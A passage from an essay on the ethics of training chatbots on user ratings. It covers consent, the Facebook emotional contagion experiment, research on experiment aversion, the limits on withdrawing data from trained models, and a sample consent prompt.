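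Whether a test counts as research also depends on its purpose. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines research as a systematic investigation designed to "develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A company that compares two chatbots to decide which to release can say that it only wants to improve its product. Similarly, in medicine, evaluating a minor change to usual care may count as quality improvement, according to *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (2020), and assigning people at random doesn't necessarily make it research.

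The same activity can face very different rules depending on who does it. For *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of what people think of chatbots' refusals, the researchers obtained a review board's approval and participants' informed consent, paid $12 an hour and screened every answer for harmful content. A company can show two answers to a million users without doing any of this. Scholars surveyed for *United in Big Data?* complained that they face stricter rules than private firms and worried about the lack of oversight of corporate research.

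The difference has some justification, because companies change their products constantly and a review board that had to approve every new button would achieve little. But it depends on who pays and why, and neither determines the risk to the user. A stricter chatbot affects the boy the same way whether the company hopes to publish a paper or sell subscriptions.

### The Facebook experiment

The best-known dispute over consent to a product test concerns an experiment that Facebook ran for one week in January 2012. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how the company changed the News Feeds of 689,003 people. For some users, each positive post by a friend had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out each time they loaded the feed. Others lost negative posts in the same way, and two control groups lost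 posts at random.

People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and about four more negative words per ten thousand. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect. These average effects are tiny, but the effect on a few vulnerable people may have been larger.

Facebook didn't ask users whether they wanted to take part in its emotional contagion experiment. The researchers wrote that everyone had accepted the company's Data Use Policy when opening an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". Two of the researchers had worked at Cornell University, whose review board decided that its rules didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected mainly that users had agreed only to the standard terms of service and that no outside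 body had properly reviewed the ethics.

The journal published an expression of concern. In it, the editor, Verma, noted that Facebook had no duty to follow the Common Rule, but worried that the company might not have fully respected the principles of getting informed consent and letting people opt out.

Facebook's policy falls far short of the conditions for consent. It gave people only general information, long before the experiment, and they couldn't withdraw from an experiment they didn't know about. A thumbs up is better in one respect, because the user gives it deliberately. But a company that treated its terms of service as consent to test a new chatbot personality would be repeating Facebook's argument.

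### Do people object to the test or to what it tests?

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, found that people's objections to experiments are less consistent than the reaction to Facebook might suggest, if that reaction is read as a wish for companies to ask first. In 16 studies with 5,873 people, participants read about someone who introduced policy A, introduced policy B, or randomly assigned people to A or B to find out which worked better. They then rated how appropriate the decision was.

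In the first study, people read about a hospital director who wanted doctors to follow safety precautions. On a five-point scale, they rated printing the precautions on doctors' badges 3.9 on average, putting them on posters 4.4, and running an experiment to compare the two 2.7. In the four experiments where the researchers coded comments, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made that complaint, although nobody had asked the people affected by the policy either.

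In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) offered a simpler explanation: people may object to an experiment because they object to one of the policies it tests. If 30% of a caterer's guests can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, a dessert containing either one draws objections from 30%. Choosing each guest's dessert at random draws objections from 60%, even if none of them dislikes experiments. Some of the original results fit this well. In a scenario about retirement plans, 19% objected to each policy and 37% to the test. When Dietvorst and colleagues estimated how people would have rated the policy they liked less, the apparent dislike of experiments disappeared in the seven scenarios they reanalysed.

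Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, settled part of the argument by having 1,955 people rate both policies and the test. Thirty-seven per cent rated the test below both policies, and 24% called the test inappropriate but objected to neither policy. The dessert explanation can't account for these ratings. But opinion was split, with 44% ranking the test worst and 37% ranking it best.

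Nobody knows how widely experiment aversion applies. Mazar and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the effect doesn't generalise. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the effect reappeared when Mazar's team copied an original study exactly. They add that the team's other versions changed too many details at once to show why the effect didn't appear in them. None of the scenarios in these studies was about a chatbot.

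The results do expose a weakness in the demand for consent to experiments. If the company gave the stricter model to every family at once, the father would have no more say than he has in a test, and nobody would learn whether that model was worse. Meyer (2019) argued in a talk that organisations in this position often have an ethical obligation to experiment. A secret test still differs from a public release because its subjects can't notice and criticise it. A company could remove much of that difference by announcing its tests and letting people leave them.

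### Is a tap too small to worry about?

Many people would say that a thumbs up is too minor to warrant all this. The father wanted a useful chatbot, he could have ignored the button, and his tap is one among millions. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* says the risk of comparing messages on social media is usually minimal, but advises more care with sensitive topics or manipulative techniques.

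This is a good argument about the rating itself but a much weaker one about the conversation sent with it, since a single chat can do a lot of harm if the wrong person reads it. The argument also doesn't apply to the combined effect of many ratings. Each rating changes the model by an undetectable amount, but companies collect them because together they change it noticeably.

Critics can also describe ratings as unpaid labour. Companies pay annotators for similar judgments, and researchers pay participants. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how people evaluate language models, paid $12.50 an hour. At that rate, a two-second tap is worth 0.7 cents, and a million taps about $7,000. But reading and comparing two 300-word answers takes about two minutes, or 42 cents, so a million careful comparisons would cost over $400,000.

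The usual reply is that users get a better product in return, often for free. That seems fair for an occasional thumbs up, which people give for their own reasons. It is less convincing when a paying subscriber has to judge two answers before continuing. Paying people for their responses wouldn't solve the whole problem. It might attract people who tap carelessly for money, and it wouldn't give the father any authority over how a chatbot advises other parents.

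### Influence over people who never answered

Consent normally lets people accept a risk to themselves or give up a right of their own. The father can let a company use his opinion, but he can't consent on behalf of the families who get different advice because of it.

Suppose 10 million parents ask a chatbot about discipline and 0.6% of them rate the answer. The company trains the chatbot on the opinions of those 60,000 people, which affects the other 9.94 million parents and their children, who may never have used the product. Even if all 60,000 fully consented, nobody asked the rest. An AI that learns from a small or homogeneous group may also pass that group's values on to other people, a risk raised in Communications of the ACM.

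On this view, influencing a widely used model is more like making a rule than sharing data, and needs a process that the people affected could accept. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media experiments* (2025) points out that researchers who act in good faith and have an ethics committee's approval can still struggle to protect users' rights, and argues for involving people in these decisions.

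Defenders of ratings can answer that every alternative has the same defect. Nobody elected the annotators or the employees who write a model's guidelines, and 60,000 parents are probably a better guide to parenting than either. Newspapers and parenting books also influence millions of families without a public mandate.

The comparison with annotators is fair, and it shows that dropping user ratings wouldn't make a model legitimate. The comparison with books is weaker, because a reader knows who wrote a book and can read a competing one, whereas the other parents can't see that the advice has changed or whose approval changed it. The company also decides how much weight the ratings get.

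A company could respond by limiting what ratings may change. It might let them affect length, layout and tone, but ask a representative group of the public what the chatbot should tell parents about punishment. This would make the answer more legitimate only if the company committed to following the group's conclusions or explaining publicly why it hadn't. Tone and advice are also hard to separate in practice, because a reward model that learns to score a firm tone highly may also score firm advice highly.

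### Withdrawing from a trained model

If the father regrets his tap, the company can delete the record and leave it out of future training. But it can't simply remove the effect from a model that has already learned from it. The training algorithm made small changes to a huge number of the model's parameters based on many people's labels together, and no part of the model corresponds to him. The sure way to remove the effect is to retrain the model without his data, which is far too expensive to do for each person. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) reports that feedback given to xAI's chatbot, Grok, can't be removed from models once the company has processed it.

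Fast training makes the problem worse. At Cursor's fastest pace, a user who changed their mind after a day could be too late to keep their answers out of four versions of the model.

Withdrawal from ordinary research has limits too. Under the ICC/ESOMAR code, researchers must delete a person's data on request only if this is feasible and doesn't compromise results they have already collected or analysed. For example, researchers don't recalculate a published average when one respondent withdraws. Unlike a published average, though, a trained model goes on giving advice.

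Deleting the record still protects the father's privacy, which is probably what most people who withdraw want. His influence on the model is too small for removing it to matter to anyone else. But if a third of users withdrew because they had misunderstood what the button did, the company would be using a model trained partly on answers it no longer had consent to use, and it would be reasonable to demand retraining.

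A 30-day waiting period before the company trains on each rating would give users a real chance to change their minds. It would also slow learning, which matters more for a coding tool that updates daily than for a chatbot that updates every few months.

### When people know what their answer is for

Telling users that their answers train an AI can change the answers. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people play the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing.

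WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* describes five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each. Players who believed they were training an AI were more likely to seek a fair share, even when it cost them money. Government Technology reports that the researchers removed a webcam icon in case people were behaving well because they felt watched. People still gave up money to make the AI fairer. Players who came back two or three days later behaved the same way, even after hearing that their choices no longer trained anything.

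Treiman and colleagues see this as a problem for systems that try to learn people's unbiased preferences, since the players stopped acting as they normally would. But the players had thought about how they wanted an AI to treat people, so their behaviour while training it may be better evidence of their values than what they do to win a few dollars. We can't tell from the experiment which behaviour better reflects what they value.

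The father might also change his mind if he knew that his rating could affect other families. He might decide that a month without a phone suits his son but shouldn't be standard advice. The company could ask both questions separately: "Did this help you?" and "Should we give other parents advice like this?" Someone who answers the second question knows that the answer is meant to affect others, so the wording helps the company get consent.

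It also encourages people to campaign. Treiman warned in WashU's account of the study that others "might have different agendas" from the fair-minded players. Ratings are an easy target because so few people give them. If a million users produce 950 responses, 500 organised activists could make up about a third of the new total by adding one each. The company could limit their influence by asking a random sample of users instead of counting every volunteer.

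AAPOR lets researchers withhold details that could bias responses, as long as they don't mislead people about the purpose. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, participants knew that they would talk to a language model and that researchers would analyse the conversation. They learned only at the end that some of them had read a description of a different model. By the same logic, an AI company could withhold which version it hopes will win, but it would have to tell users that it trains on the conversation.

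### A prompt that asks for consent

A product could record the thumbs up on its own, with no conversation attached, and then show a second box:

> Thanks for rating this answer. May we also use this conversation to train future models? It could change how the assistant answers other people, and our reviewers may read it. You have 30 days to change your mind. After that, we can't remove the conversation's effect on the model.

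The two buttons, "Share this conversation" and "Just send my rating", would be the same size, and closing the box would count as a refusal. If the company also wanted to train on the rating alone, it would have to make that clear on the first screen. Experiments need a separate setting that users see before a test begins, as in OpenAI's plan to let people volunteer to try new versions.

Users may not understand what they have been told. To check, the company could ask a small sample of them afterwards whether their conversation might affect what other people see, and rewrite the box if many of them get it wrong.

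No one seems to have published a measurement of how many users such a box would put off. The Insights Association accepts that merely naming a study's sponsor may stop some people from taking part, but gives no figure. The loss would probably be in conversations rather than ratings, since the user has already tapped when the box appears.

Suppose a product receives 6,000 ratings, of which 4,800 are thumbs up. If 40% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied ones agree to share, the company gets 2,040 conversations, about a third of what it would have taken without asking. The company could ask more people to make up the difference, but the bigger problem is that 94% of the shared conversations come from satisfied users, compared with 80% of the ratings.

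Keeping the ratings separate lets the company see this distortion and correct the balance by weighting. It still can't know whether the 120 dissatisfied users who shared had the same complaints as the 1,080 who didn't, and people with the most private problems are probably the least willing to share.

To estimate what it loses by telling users about the training, the company could test several honest versions of the box against one another. Comparing them with a version that hides the training would give a cleaner estimate, but the company would then be taking some users' conversations without the consent the box is meant to obtain.
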